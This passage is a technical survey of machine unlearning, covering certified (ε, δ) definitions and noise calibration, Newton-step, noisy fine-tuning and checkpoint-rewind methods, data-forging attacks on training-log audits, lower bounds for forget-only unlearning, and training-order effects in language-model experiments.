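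Definitions differ in which model they compare the unlearned model with. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, allow any reference procedure that never sees the forget set. They mostly use the unlearning procedure itself, applied to a model trained on the retain set with nothing to forget. The reference model can then contain as much noise as the unlearned one, so a certificate doesn't guarantee a useful model. Mu and Klabjan point out that the certificate would hold perfectly if training and unlearning both ignored the data and drew random parameters from the same normal distribution.

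The definition also assumes that deletion requests don't depend on earlier published models. Chourasia and Shah (2023), in *Forget Unlearning*, show that even retraining can fail to protect a deleted record if people decide what to delete after seeing a published model. Suppose Bob withdraws his data only if the model makes a certain prediction, and it makes that prediction only if Ann's record is in the data. If Ann later has her record deleted too, the absence of Bob's record from the retrained model still reveals that hers was in the original data.

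### Distance and noise

The usual way to earn a certificate has two parts. The developer proves that the parameters from unlearning and the parameters from the reference procedure can never be more than some distance Δ apart, then adds enough random noise to hide a difference of that size. With a separate draw from a bell curve of standard deviation σ for each parameter, the standard rule for ε up to 1 is

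σ = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 9.7Δ. The auditor must then distinguish two bell curves whose centres are at most about a tenth of a standard deviation apart. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the best possible test detects 1.3 per cent of unlearned models, slightly below the certificate's limit. If σ were equal to Δ, the same test would detect 9 per cent.

Δ has to cover the worst case. In the one-parameter example, the original and retrained models were 1/3 apart, but a forget label of 200 instead of 2 would have put them 66 apart, so no finite Δ is large enough unless the labels are limited. The developer also cannot measure the distance for the actual forget set and scale the noise to that, because measuring it would require retraining, and the amount of noise could itself reveal something about the deleted records.

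The total noise grows with the number of parameters: in a model with d parameters, it typically moves them a distance of about σ√d. With a million parameters and σ = 9.7Δ, this is 9,700 times the distance the noise has to hide. How much this harms the model depends on how sensitive its outputs are to random changes in the parameters, but a developer wants Δ to be small before adding any noise. The three designs below differ mainly in how they limit Δ.

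(A model trained with differential privacy already has a certificate, and the developer can leave it unchanged when a request arrives. But the noise has to hide every record in the dataset, including those that nobody wants to delete. Koloskova and colleagues calculate that to cover k deletions, the variance of this noise has to grow at least with the square of k.)

### A Newton step for convex losses

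The method of Guo and colleagues applies to linear models with a convex loss, such as logistic regression. Training minimises

sum of the losses on n examples + (λn/2)|w|²

where w is the list of parameters and λ sets the penalty on large ones. At the minimum w*, the slopes from all the examples and the penalty add up to zero. Deleting an example removes its contribution g, so the remaining loss has slope −g at w*. The method then takes one step of Newton's method, which approximates the remaining loss with a parabola and jumps to its lowest point:

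new w = w* + H<sup>−1</sup>g

where H is the curvature of the remaining loss at w*. Apart from the penalty's share of g, this step raises the loss on the deleted example, as gradient ascent does. But the curvature determines its direction and length, and the method takes it only once.

With squared error the loss is exactly a parabola, so the step reaches the retrained model and needs no noise. This is the correction that took θ from 4/3 to 1 in the one-parameter example. With other losses the step misses slightly, and the remaining loss still has some slope at the new w. Guo and colleagues prove that the size of this leftover slope is at most

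4γC² / (λ²(n − 1))

where C limits the slope of the loss on any one example and γ limits how fast the curvature of the loss can change. For logistic regression on inputs of length at most 1, C is 1 and γ is 1/4, so the limit is 1/(λ²(n − 1)). With 10,000 remaining examples it is 1 if λ = 0.01 and 100 if λ = 0.001. A weaker penalty leaves the minimum less firmly fixed, so deleting an example can move it further.

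The direction of the leftover slope could reveal what the developer deleted. To hide it, Guo and colleagues add a term b·w to the loss before training, where b is a random vector. If unlearning leaves a slope u, the resulting model is the exact minimum of the loss with b − u in place of b. An observer doesn't know b, and if b varies widely enough, b − u is nearly as likely as b, so the observer cannot reliably tell an imperfect deletion from a perfect retraining with a different random vector.

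The spread σ of b, which the developer chooses at the start, sets a budget for later deletions. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the leftover slopes may add up to about σ/4.4. With σ = 10 and a worst-case limit of 1 per deletion, the budget covers two deletions before the developer has to retrain. In practice it lasts much longer, because Guo and colleagues also derive a smaller limit from the actual data. In their experiments on telling handwritten 3s from 8s, this limit was several orders of magnitude below the worst-case one, and the true leftover slope was smaller still. Oddly shaped digits required the largest corrections.

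The certificate requires bounded inputs and a model trained to the exact minimum of a loss that includes a penalty and the random term. For deep networks, Guo and colleagues apply it only to a final linear layer. The earlier layers must be trained either on public data, which nobody will ask to delete, or with differential privacy.

Later work found that one Newton step can be too inaccurate even for a linear model. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) studies models in which the number of parameters grows with the number of examples. Deleting one of n examples requires a noise scale of order 1/√n after one Newton step and 1/n after two. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, the scale falls from 1/100 to 1/10,000. The noise needed after a single step also damages what the model should retain.

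### Fine-tuning with clipping and noise

Koloskova and colleagues note that fine-tuning on the retain set, a common heuristic, may cause some forgetting but does not provide a certificate. Their method adds clipping and noise to this fine-tuning.

The program first clips the original model. If the list of parameters is longer than a chosen radius C<sub>0</sub>, it scales them all down until the length equals C<sub>0</sub>. Any two clipped models are at most 2C<sub>0</sub> apart, whatever data or training method produced them. The program then fine-tunes for T steps:

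new θ = θ − η × (clipped retain gradient + λθ) + noise

Clipping limits the length of each gradient to C<sub>1</sub>. Now compare a run that starts from the original model with one that starts from a model trained on the retain set alone. They begin at most 2C<sub>0</sub> apart, and each step's gradients can add at most 2ηC<sub>1</sub> to the distance. Without the shrinking term λθ, the variance of the noise at each step has to be

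σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) × (C<sub>0</sub> + ηC<sub>1</sub>T)² / (ε²T)

For ε = 1, δ = 0.00001, C<sub>0</sub> = 20, C<sub>1</sub> = 10 and η = 0.01, adding all the noise to the clipped model at once would require σ = 194. Spreading it over 200 steps would require σ = 29 per step. The total noise is larger, but fine-tuning between additions can repair some of the damage.

The shrinking term greatly reduces the noise required. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, Koloskova and colleagues kept the same C<sub>0</sub>, C<sub>1</sub> and η and set λ = 50, which halves every parameter at each step and therefore halves the existing distance between the two runs. With this shrinking and a tighter calculation, σ = 0.25 was enough. The network had about 20,000 parameters, so the noise at each step still had a length of about 35, more than the 20 allowed for the whole clipped model. Accuracy fell almost to zero during the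 30 noisy steps. Ordinary fine-tuning then restored it, and within about one epoch the model was more accurate than one retrained from scratch for the same time.

The later fine-tuning needs no clipping or noise. It uses only the certified model and the retain set, so it cannot reveal anything more about the forget set, and the certificate still holds.

A variant clips the whole model instead of the gradient at every step. Each noisy step then multiplies δ by a factor below 1. At ε = 1, with σ equal to the clipping radius, the factor is about 0.51, so about 17 steps reduce δ from 1 to 0.00001.

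The proofs for both versions allow any loss and any original training method. This is a large advance over the Newton step, since the developer needs no knowledge of the shape of a deep network's loss. But the developer needs the retain set and must run the noisy steps without momentum, a common technique that reuses earlier gradients. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that the noise makes the method harder to scale to models with very many parameters. Their two smallest networks had about 4,000 and 20,000 parameters, and in tests with a larger network they unlearned only a newly trained section on top of fixed layers trained on public data.

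### Rewinding to an earlier checkpoint

Mu and Klabjan's method restarts training from an earlier checkpoint, which the forget set had less time to affect. The developer trains for T steps of gradient descent, saves the parameters from K steps before the end, and adds noise to the final model before using it. When a deletion request arrives, the developer loads the saved parameters, takes K steps on the retain set alone, and adds fresh noise.

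The proof compares this run with one that started from the same parameters and used only the retain set throughout. During the first T − K steps, the forget examples push the two runs apart. After that both runs follow the same loss, but the distance between them can keep growing, because the gradients at two different points can differ. The resulting limit is

Δ = (2mG/(Ln)) × h(K), with h(K) = ((1 + ηLn/(n − m))<sup>T−K</sup> − 1) × (1 + ηL)<sup>K</sup>

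The forget set contains m of the n training examples, G is an upper bound on the norm of any example's gradient, and L is an upper bound on how fast that gradient changes as the parameters change. If K = T, the method is full retraining, so h is zero and no noise is needed.

The benefit of a partial rewind depends heavily on ηL. Suppose training took 100 steps and the forget set is 1 per cent of the data. With ηL = 0.01, h is 1.7 without rewinding and 1.1 after rewinding half the steps. With ηL = 0.1, h is about 15,000 without rewinding, about 14,000 after rewinding half the steps, and still about 1,300 after rewinding 99 of them. This is a worst-case limit, and the real distance may be far smaller, but the noise has to be scaled to the limit.

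A developer who saved no checkpoint can reconstruct one by running training backwards. If a step took the parameters from θ<sub>t</sub> to θ<sub>t+1</sub>, then

θ<sub>t</sub> = θ<sub>t+1</sub> + η × gradient at θ<sub>t</sub>

The unknown θ<sub>t</sub> is on both sides of the equation, so the program has to solve for it, and there is one solution if ηL is below 1. Gradient ascent on the same loss uses the gradient at θ<sub>t+1</sub> instead, so it reaches a different point. For example, if the loss is θ²/2 and η = 0.5, a training step takes θ from 4 to 2. Solving θ = 2 + 0.5θ recovers 4, while an ascent step from 2 leads to 3.

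The certificate requires a smooth loss, known values of G and L, and gradient descent that uses the whole dataset at every step. Mu and Klabjan's experiments instead used large batches, estimated G and L by sampling, and trained a ResNet-18, an image network whose standard version contains non-smooth functions. Their results are evidence that rewinding works in practice, but the proof does not strictly cover those runs.

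### Less noise through retain sensitivity

Many certified methods take their noise rule from differential privacy, which uses the largest change in output that adding or removing a few records could cause in any dataset. This quantity is called global sensitivity. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026), in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, show that unlearning needs to consider only datasets that contain the actual retain set. They define retain sensitivity as

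the largest |f(retain set with Z added) − f(retain set)| over all sets Z of at most m records

where f is the output before noise.

The median of a small dataset shows how much retain sensitivity and global sensitivity can differ. Suppose salaries can range from 0 to 1,000 thousand euros, and the five people who remain in a dataset earn 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52 thousand. Adding a sixth record would move the median by at most 0.5 thousand, so the retain sensitivity is 0.5 thousand. Global sensitivity also covers every other possible dataset, including one with salaries of 0, 0, 0, 1,000 and 1,000 thousand. Adding another 1,000 thousand there would move the median from 0 to 500 thousand, so the global sensitivity is 500 thousand. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the noise is about 4.8 thousand euros with retain sensitivity and 4.8 million with global sensitivity.

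Differential privacy cannot use this shortcut, because the amount of noise would reveal something about records it has to hide. In unlearning, both procedures end with the same retain set and calculate the same amount of noise, so that amount reveals nothing about which records were deleted. It may reveal something about the retained records, which the certificate does not protect.

The usual noise calculation for the Newton step uses only the curvature that the penalty guarantees. The retained data often make the loss much more curved, which reduces the noise needed. Heinzler and colleagues prove that the limit on the noise shrinks with the cube of the ratio between the two curvatures. If the penalty guarantees a curvature of 0.001 and the retained data provide 0.01, the method needs a thousandth of the noise. In their experiments on handwritten digits with a weak penalty, noise based on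 global sensitivity reduced classifiers almost to guessing, while noise based on retain sensitivity left them close to the accuracy of retraining.

The calculation requires full access to the retain set. Heinzler and colleagues leave open how to do it efficiently, and their examples are medians, graphs and models with convex losses, so the approach does not yet offer a low-compute certificate for a large language model.

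### Heuristic methods against the same requirements

The table compares the three certified designs with the heuristic methods in the earlier sections.

| Requirement | Newton step | Noisy fine-tuning | Rewind-to-delete | Heuristic methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the distance | From the curvature of the loss | From clipping | From the smoothness of the loss and the number of steps | None in general |
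| Noise scaled to that limit | In the training loss | At every unlearning step | After training and after unlearning | None |
| Condition on the original training | Exact minimum of a convex loss with a penalty | None | Gradient descent on the whole dataset | None |
| Use of the forget set in unlearning | One correction of a fixed size | None | None | Often many steps that raise its loss |

The certified designs are meant to produce a model that could have come from training on the retain set alone. None of them rewards low performance on the forget set.

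Heuristic methods generally have no proven limit on how far the unlearned model is from the retrained model. The proof that NPO drifts slowly does not provide one, because it concerns the distance from the original model.

The absence of noise alone rules out a certificate. If training and unlearning involve no randomness, each produces a single model, and an auditor who can calculate both can always tell them apart unless they are identical. When the models differ and S contains only the unlearned one, the first inequality becomes 1 ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × 0 + δ, which requires δ = 1.

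Real training starts from random parameters and uses the examples in random order, which makes an auditor's work harder. But nobody knows the probabilities of the resulting models well enough to prove a limit on their ratio. A program that takes all its random choices from a 32-bit seed can produce at most about 4.3 billion different models, and the models that unlearning can produce may not overlap at all with those that retraining can produce. This randomness may give some practical protection, because no real auditor could list all the models, but the definition has to hold against an auditor who could.

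Adding noise to the output of a heuristic method does not help unless the developer knows how much noise is enough. Suppose the unlearned and retrained parameters are 10 apart and the developer adds noise with σ = 1. An auditor who attributes each noisy model to the nearer of the two will be wrong about three times in ten million.

Clipping the finished model would limit its distance from a retrained model clipped the same way. A developer could run any heuristic method, clip the result to a radius of 20, add noise with σ = 194 to every parameter, and have a valid certificate at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. But the same certificate would hold if the developer skipped the unlearning and applied the same clipping and noise to the original model. The guarantee would come entirely from the noise, which would make most networks useless.

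Fine-tuning on the retain set is the heuristic method closest to a certified one, since Koloskova and colleagues made it certifiable by adding clipping and noise. A method whose loss includes a forget-set term is harder to certify. Ordinary training after the noisy steps preserves the certificate only if it doesn't use the forget set, so a developer who then used gradient ascent to lower the forget-set score further would lose the certificate.

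Tests cannot supply the missing proof either, because the guarantee must hold for every dataset D and every forget set F, and tests can cover only some of them. Even for one dataset and one forget set, confirming a failure rate below 0.00001 with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300,000 runs without a failure. The comparison with 100 retrained models described earlier was unusually thorough, but 100 runs without a failure would only establish a rate below about 3 per cent.

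### The forging argument

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that inspecting a finished model's parameters cannot prove that the model contains no influence from a deleted record, because the same parameters can arise with or without the record.

Each training step depends on its small batch of examples only through their average gradient, so two batches with the same average gradient lead to the same parameters. In a model that predicts one number for everybody and is trained on squared error, the average gradient depends only on the average label. A batch with labels 1 and 3 therefore produces the same step as a batch with labels 2 and 2. If the person with label 3 asks for deletion, the developer can point out that the second batch would have produced exactly the same model.

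A training log does not prove that a model was trained without the deleted record. Suppose the developer must submit every saved state of the model and the batch used at each step. An auditor recalculates each step and accepts the log if every result matches the next saved state within a small tolerance, which allows for differences between computers. A dishonest developer can keep all the saved states and swap only the batches that contained the deleted record for others that pass the check. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. The model is unchanged, but according to the new log it never trained on the record.

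They prove that close matches exist when batches are large. If the gradients of single examples have variance v, the average over a batch of b examples has variance v/b, so large batches drawn from the same source have nearly the same gradient. The chance that a batch's gradient is more than a distance t from the overall average is at most v/(bt²). With v = 1 and t = 0.01, this limit is 1 per cent for a batch of a million examples, but it gives no information for batches of 10,000 or fewer. The theorem therefore shows that forging is possible in principle, but not that it is easy at ordinary batch sizes.

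Thudi and colleagues also tested replacing batches that contained a deleted image, using a small network for MNIST digits. For each replacement, they drew many random batches without the image and chose the one whose training step was closest to the original batch's step. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting parameters differed from the saved ones by about 0.000001.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that a claim of deletion can concern only the procedure that produced a model. This is a strong objection to any definition that considers only whether the final parameters could have come from the retain set, because a developer could satisfy it by doing nothing. The (ε, δ) definition is less vulnerable. Training on the same retain set with two different forget sets leads to two different original models. The reference procedure uses only the retain set, so its results are the same in both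 cases. A developer who does nothing delivers two clearly different models, which cannot both be nearly indistinguishable from the same reference. But a certificate is still a property of a procedure, and Thudi and colleagues point out that someone has to check that the developer ran it.

### How exact can a forgery be?

Later researchers have disputed how well forging works. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), by Baluta and colleagues, gives conditions under which no other batch could have produced a given training step. An auditor can check these conditions efficiently on the saved states, and they held at every state sampled in the experiments. In a talk on the paper, Baluta proposed using the test in court when artists accuse companies of training on their work.

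This result concerns exact forgery. Baluta and colleagues argue that an auditor should accept no error, because the same program run on the same hardware with the same seeds should give identical results. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, consider this unrealistic when the original hardware is unavailable. They instead measured how much honest recalculations differ and compared this with the errors of existing forging methods.

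When a forger had to replace a whole batch, the errors in two common number formats were at least 10,000 times larger than the largest differences that arise without forgery. In bfloat16, a less precise format, they were still 100 times larger. An auditor with a sensible tolerance would easily detect such a forgery.

A single deletion request is harder for the auditor to check, because the forger has to replace only one example per batch. In bfloat16, with one example in a batch of 100 replaced, the forger's errors were sometimes no larger than an honest trainer's and sometimes about ten times larger. In the more precise formats, they ranged from about ten times to nearly 100,000 times the honest trainer's. The forger also has to succeed every time the example appears, which is usually once per pass through the data. This is difficult early in training, when the example still has a large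 gradient and few other examples can produce a similar one.

Choosing the tolerance is also difficult. Suliman and colleagues found that honest recalculations for a small MNIST network differed by about 0.00000001 on the same type of graphics processor, but could differ by 0.000001 between types. An auditor who used the smaller figure as the tolerance would reject an honest developer with different hardware. The larger figure is about the size of the forging error that Thudi and colleagues reported for a similar network.

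Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove in *The Measure of Deception* that the set of examples whose gradient matches a given one to within a tolerance t has a volume that shrinks like t<sup>(d−r)/2</sup>. Here d is the number of values in an example, and r depends on the model. For linear regression, r is 2, so with images of 784 pixels and t = 0.01, the volume is of order 10<sup>−782</sup>. A forger would therefore almost never find a match by drawing examples at random, and would have to construct unusual ones that an auditor could detect with statistical tests.

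This reasoning is convincing for constructed examples but not for duplicates. If the retain set contains an exact copy of the deleted record, the copy looks ordinary and has the same gradient as the deleted record at every step. The forged log would have to use that copy twice as often as other records. To catch this, an auditor would need to check how often each record appears as well as whether the steps are correct. Thudi and colleagues place no restrictions on the order or frequency of examples in a log, so forging is easier than it would be under such an audit.

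Researchers are also trying to remove the need to trust the developer's log. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that a computation took place without revealing its private inputs, and is designed to resist both exact and approximate forgery. If the unlearning procedure is certified, such a proof would show that the mathematical guarantee applies to the model the developer delivers. Gradient ascent and NPO have no theorem about how close the result is to retraining, so a proof would show only that the developer ran the program.

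## What the forget set alone cannot reveal

Koloskova and colleagues made one heuristic method, fine-tuning on the retain set, certifiable by adding clipping and noise. But when a developer runs gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO without a retain loss, the method's only inputs are the original model and the forget set. For many learning algorithms, those two inputs do not determine the retrained model, so even a better analysis could not prove that the method comes close to retraining.

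### Two datasets, one trained model

In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) use the term "forget-only unlearning" for the setting where the procedure receives the trained model and the examples to delete, but no retained data, training logs, checkpoints or stored statistics.

One of their examples is a learner that returns the smallest number labelled positive and uses it as a threshold. Suppose the positive numbers are 3 and 4 in one dataset, and 3 and 9 in another. The learner returns 3 for both. If the person who contributed the 3 asks for its deletion, retraining gives 4 on the first dataset and 9 on the second. But in both cases an unlearning procedure gets only a model with threshold 3 and a request to delete 3. Returning 4 is wrong for the second dataset, returning 9 is wrong for the first, and a compromise such as 6.5 is wrong for both.

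The learner discarded the 4 or the 9 because the threshold did not depend on it. Forging also relies on different datasets giving the same model, but the problem here is that the datasets give different models once the forget set is removed.

### A lower bound on ε

Like Koloskova and colleagues, Radić and colleagues compare the result of unlearning with the result of running the same procedure on the retrained model with an empty deletion request. They also require that an empty request leave a model nearly unchanged, so that a procedure cannot be certified by adding noise alone.

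Suppose an empty request returns the model unchanged in at least 99 per cent of runs. No single run can return both 4 and 9, so at least one of these answers has a probability of at most one half. Say it is 4. On the dataset with 3 and 4, unlearning then gives something other than 4 at least half the time, while the reference run does so at most 1 per cent of the time. The certificate's first inequality becomes

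0.5 ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × 0.01 + δ

With a negligible δ, e<sup>ε</sup> must be at least 50, so ε is at least 3.9. At that minimum, an auditor who wrongly flags 1 per cent of reference models could catch half of the unlearned ones. Making the empty request more reliable raises this lower bound, which reaches 13.1 if the request changes the model only once in a million runs.

The general theorem covers J datasets that give the same trained model but whose retrained models lie at least Δ apart after deletion of the same forget set. Choose any distance r below Δ/2, and let u be a bound on the chance that a reference run ends more than r from its retrained model. Then

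ε ≥ the larger of log J + (1/γ) log(1 − u) and (1/γ) log((J − 1)/J) − log u

Here γ = 1 − 1/α, where α is the order of the Rényi divergence. Radić and colleagues use this divergence to measure how far apart two distributions are. As α grows without limit, γ approaches 1 and the guarantee becomes an ordinary certificate with δ = 0. With J = 2 and u = 0.01, the second expression then gives the 3.9 calculated above. With 1,000 possible datasets, the first expression gives 6.9.

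The proof places a ball of radius r around each retrained model. The balls do not overlap, because r is less than half the distance between any two centres. For each dataset, the reference run lands in that dataset's ball with probability at least 1 − u. But the unlearning procedure has the same input for all J datasets, so it has one output distribution, which the guarantee requires to be close to all J reference distributions. It must therefore give every ball a probability of at least e<sup>−ε</sup>(1 − u)<sup>1/γ</sup>. These J probabilities cannot sum to more than 1, which gives the first expression. The second comes from applying the guarantee in the other direction, to the probability of landing outside each ball. A weaker version of the theorem covers randomised training, where the datasets give similar distributions of models instead of the same model.

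### Gaps that no fixed noise can hide

In the threshold example, the possible numbers limit how far apart the retrained models can be. A hard-margin support vector machine has no such limit. It returns the shortest weight vector w for which y(w·x) is at least 1 on every training example, where x is the input and y is its label, +1 or −1.

Both datasets contain the forget example (0.1, 0) with label +1. The first also has (0.1, 0.1) with label +1 and (−0.1, −0.1) with label −1. The second also has (0.1, −0.1) with label +1 and (−0.1, 0.1) with label −1. Training gives w = (10, 0) on both, because the forget example requires a first weight of at least 10 and these weights satisfy the other constraints. Retraining without the forget example gives (5, 5) on the first dataset and (5, −5) on the second. The retrained classifiers' boundaries are at right angles, and their weights are 10 apart.

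If all the inputs are ten times smaller, the weights are 100 apart, and the gap keeps growing without limit as the inputs shrink. No fixed amount of noise can hide every such gap. With two weights, noise of standard deviation 1, α = 2 and a gap of 100, the theorem requires ε to be at least about 277, even though the developer deletes only one example.

The median has the same weakness, within the range of the data. A dataset of six zeros and four values of −100 has a median of 0, and so does a dataset of six zeros and four values of 100. Deleting three zeros from each changes the median to −100 in the first and 100 in the second.

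Radić and colleagues prove that such examples exist for a broad class of learners that minimise the number of classification errors. Their proof repeats the forget examples until they outnumber the retained ones, but few real deletion requests cover more than half of the data. The support vector machine is the more worrying case, because a single deletion is enough and the dataset can be any size above two.

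### The missing curvature

Ridge regression, linear regression with a penalty on large parameters, shows more precisely what a forget-only method may lack. Suppose every example belongs to exactly one category and has the label +1 or −1. The model has one coefficient per category, equal to S/(n + λ), where S is the sum of the category's labels, n is its number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. A category with equal numbers of both labels has a coefficient of 0, however many examples it contains.

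Now somebody asks the developer to delete one example labelled +1, and λ is 1. If the category had one example of each label, the retrained coefficient is −1/2. With two of each it is −1/4, and with three of each it is −1/6. Gradient ascent on the deleted example moves the coefficient in the right direction, but the developer can't tell from the model and that example alone how far to move it.

The missing number is the curvature of the loss on the retained data. The Newton step in certified unlearning divides by this curvature, which is how it finds the right distance. Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, estimate it from a surrogate dataset that resembles the original training data:

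estimated retain curvature = (n × surrogate curvature − m × forget curvature) / (n − m)

where m of the n training examples are in the forget set. They then take the Newton step and add noise that grows with the statistical distance between the surrogate and the original data. This gives a certificate without the retained examples, but only if the curvature of the loss stays above a fixed positive minimum. The developer must also know the statistical distance exactly. In practice, Basaran and colleagues estimate it from the model and the surrogate data, and they acknowledge that this can weaken the guarantee.

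### How much the model would have to remember

A learner could avoid the problem by storing enough information in the model for later deletions. Radić and colleagues calculate how much information this would require, measured in bits the model reveals about its training data.

The threshold learner trains on n examples, one placed at random in each of n equal stretches of the N possible positions. The ordinary model contains only the smallest positive position, which takes log(N/n) bits. With a million positions and 1,000 examples, that is about 10 bits.

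To support deletion, the model must handle requests to remove the smallest positive example, the two smallest, or any number up to m. Each request exposes a different next-smallest example, so running the unlearning procedure on all of them would reveal m further positions. None of these positions gives any information about the others, so the model must contain about m log(N/n) bits, or about 1,000 bits if m is 100. Allowing the procedure to return the wrong position 5 per cent of the time only lowers this to about 920 bits. The result holds for m up to half of n, where the model must store about half of the information in this dataset.

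The contrast is even larger for ridge regression. In a set of 8,000 examples with balanced labels, every coefficient can be 0, so no one can infer anything from the ordinary model about how many examples each category has. But supporting exact deletion of single examples can require almost 1,600 bits.

Unlearning still needs the information when it is stored outside the model. *Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes* (2023) uses a dataset that contains either one or two copies of each of many values. Deleting one copy of a value and checking whether the value still counts reveals how many copies there were, so the stored information must grow in proportion to the number of values. In *The Space Complexity of Learning-Unlearning Algorithms*, Cherapanamjeri, Garg and colleagues (2025) study the easier task of deciding only whether any rule of a given kind fits the remaining examples. For thresholds,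 this still takes central memory proportional to the size of the dataset if people may delete any number of examples. The central memory can be much smaller if each person keeps a small "ticket" of information and returns it with the deletion request.

Unlike these bounds, Radić and colleagues' apply to particular learning algorithms and to procedures that may be only approximately correct. They imply a trade-off for privacy, since a model that can delete anyone's data without help may have to retain more about everyone than an ordinary model does.

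### The same data in a different order

Yu and colleagues examine when the model trained on the forget set, which the forget set alone also cannot reveal. In the earlier example, the model predicts one number and moves its prediction halfway towards each record. If the record to forget is 4 and the retained records are 8 and then 6, training ends at 5.5 when the model trains on 4 first and at 4.5 when it trains on 4 last. Retraining without 4 gives 5 in both cases.

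Gradient ascent on the squared error for the record 4, with a learning rate of 0.05, increases the model's distance from 4 by 10 per cent at each step.

| Ascent steps | Saw 4 first | Saw 4 last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.50 | 4.50 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 6.92 | 4.97 | 1.95 |
| 20 | 14.09 | 7.36 | 6.73 |

The model trained on 4 last comes very close to 5 at the seventh step. The model trained on it first starts above 5 and only moves further away. No number of steps works for both models, and a developer who does not know the training order cannot tell which rule to use.

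Yu and colleagues prove a general version for linear regression with more parameters than examples. They train one model on dataset A and then B, and another on B and then A, with a penalty in each stage for moving far from the previous parameters. Both models then go through the same gradient ascent on the forget set. If their parameters initially differ by Δ<sub>0</sub>, the difference after t steps is

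Δ<sub>t</sub> = (I + M)<sup>t</sup> Δ<sub>0</sub>, with M = (2η/k) X<sup>T</sup>X

Here X is the table of forget inputs, k is the number of forget examples, η is the learning rate and I is the identity matrix. The forget labels do not appear because they change both models by the same amount. In the example above, M is 0.1, so each step multiplies the difference by 1.1.

When the model has many parameters, M is zero in directions orthogonal to the forget inputs, so the difference between the two models stays the same there. In the other directions, it grows at every step. If the data come from continuous distributions, the two models differ in at least one of these directions with probability 1. Their average squared difference in predictions on test data then eventually exceeds a constant times (1 + ρ)<sup>2t</sup>, where ρ is an average of the growth rates in M. If both models were within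 an average squared difference of τ from the retrained model, they could differ from each other by at most 4τ. Once their difference exceeds 4τ, at most one of them can be within τ of the retrained model.

The theorem covers gradient ascent on squared error, whose slope keeps increasing as the error grows. The slope of a language model's loss with respect to the true token's score never exceeds 1 in size, so the divergence need not be exponential there. The proof also does not cover NPO or SimNPO. The argument assumes that both models share one retrained target. If the order of the retained datasets also changed, retraining in each order could give a different target, and each unlearned model might match its own.

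### Experiments on language models

The training-order experiments described earlier avoid the problem of different targets. Yu and colleagues kept the three retained datasets (general instructions, TOFU and school mathematics) in the same order and changed only where the refusals of unsafe requests came in the sequence. They did this with five Llama and Qwen models of 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, and tested gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO on each of the 20 resulting versions.

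Their forget score is the fall in the average log-probability of the refusal and 20 similar phrases. The table gives the scores after one pass of gradient ascent.

| Model | Refusals first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.893 | 5.341 | 6.346 | 0.178 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.851 | 7.203 | 8.217 | 2.920 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.475 | 0.330 | 0.621 | 0.146 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.330 | 10.082 | 8.143 | 0.547 |
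| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.119 | 1.368 | 2.704 | −0.855 |

For the smallest Llama model, a fall of 7.893 means the probability dropped by a factor of about 2,700, while a fall of 0.178 means it dropped by a factor of only 1.2. The negative score in the last row means refusals became more likely on average, although the developer was trying to remove them.

Yu and colleagues call the slow unlearning of recently learned data the "recency effect". It occurred in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, and both exceptions used SimNPO on a Qwen model. They suggest that the model fits its last dataset especially closely because training usually lowers the learning rate near the end. This would fit with gradient ascent, whose steps are small while the model is still confident. But confidence cannot be the whole explanation, because in two of the Llama models, versions with nearly the same initial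 predictions on both forget and retained prompts diverged during identical unlearning.

The order also affected other abilities. After gradient ascent, the change in accuracy on mathematics problems varied by 24 percentage points between the four versions of Llama 2 13B, and by 28 points for Qwen2.5 14B. Repeating the Qwen2.5 1.5B experiment with four random seeds gave similar results in the first few steps and more varied results later. The recency effect appeared at every learning rate tested for Qwen2.5 1.5B, but only at the larger ones for a Llama model.

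Yu and colleagues showed experimentally that the same procedure leads to different results depending on the training order. This rules out a guarantee for all orders, but it does not show that every version fails. They did not measure how close any of these models came to a retrained one.

Recently learned data is hard to remove only if the developer has no training history. The version that saw the refusals last had a checkpoint from just before that stage, trained only on the other three datasets, and restoring that checkpoint would delete the refusals exactly. In experiments on a logistic loss, with an optimiser that uses information from past steps, *Form and Function* (2026) finds that recent data is easier to unlearn. The two findings are compatible because the most accurate practical method in those experiments replayed part of the training history.

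### Methods the results leave untouched

Neither result applies to methods that use retained data, stored training state or a modified training process. Most of the heuristic methods described earlier use retained data. These include fine-tuning on the retain set, gradient difference, KL minimisation, SCRUB and RMU, as well as NPO and SimNPO with a retain loss. They still have no certificate because they lack the necessary bound and noise, which further work might supply.

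A few retained examples do not always provide the missing information. Suppose the threshold learner has 1,000 retained examples and the unlearning procedure sees a random 50 of them. The sample has a 95 per cent chance of omitting the next-smallest positive example. If it does, the procedure is hardly better off than one that sees only the forget set, because many datasets are still consistent with its input.

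Stored checkpoints offer another way out. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, propose Model State Arithmetic (MSA), which takes a checkpoint from before the model saw the forget set and fine-tunes it on the forget set. The resulting change in the parameters is the "forget vector". MSA then subtracts a multiple of this vector from the final model:

unlearned parameters = final parameters − a × forget vector

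On TOFU and another benchmark, MSA brought models closer to the retrained reference than existing methods did. Closer checkpoints worked better, but those from hundreds of billions of tokens earlier could still be effective.

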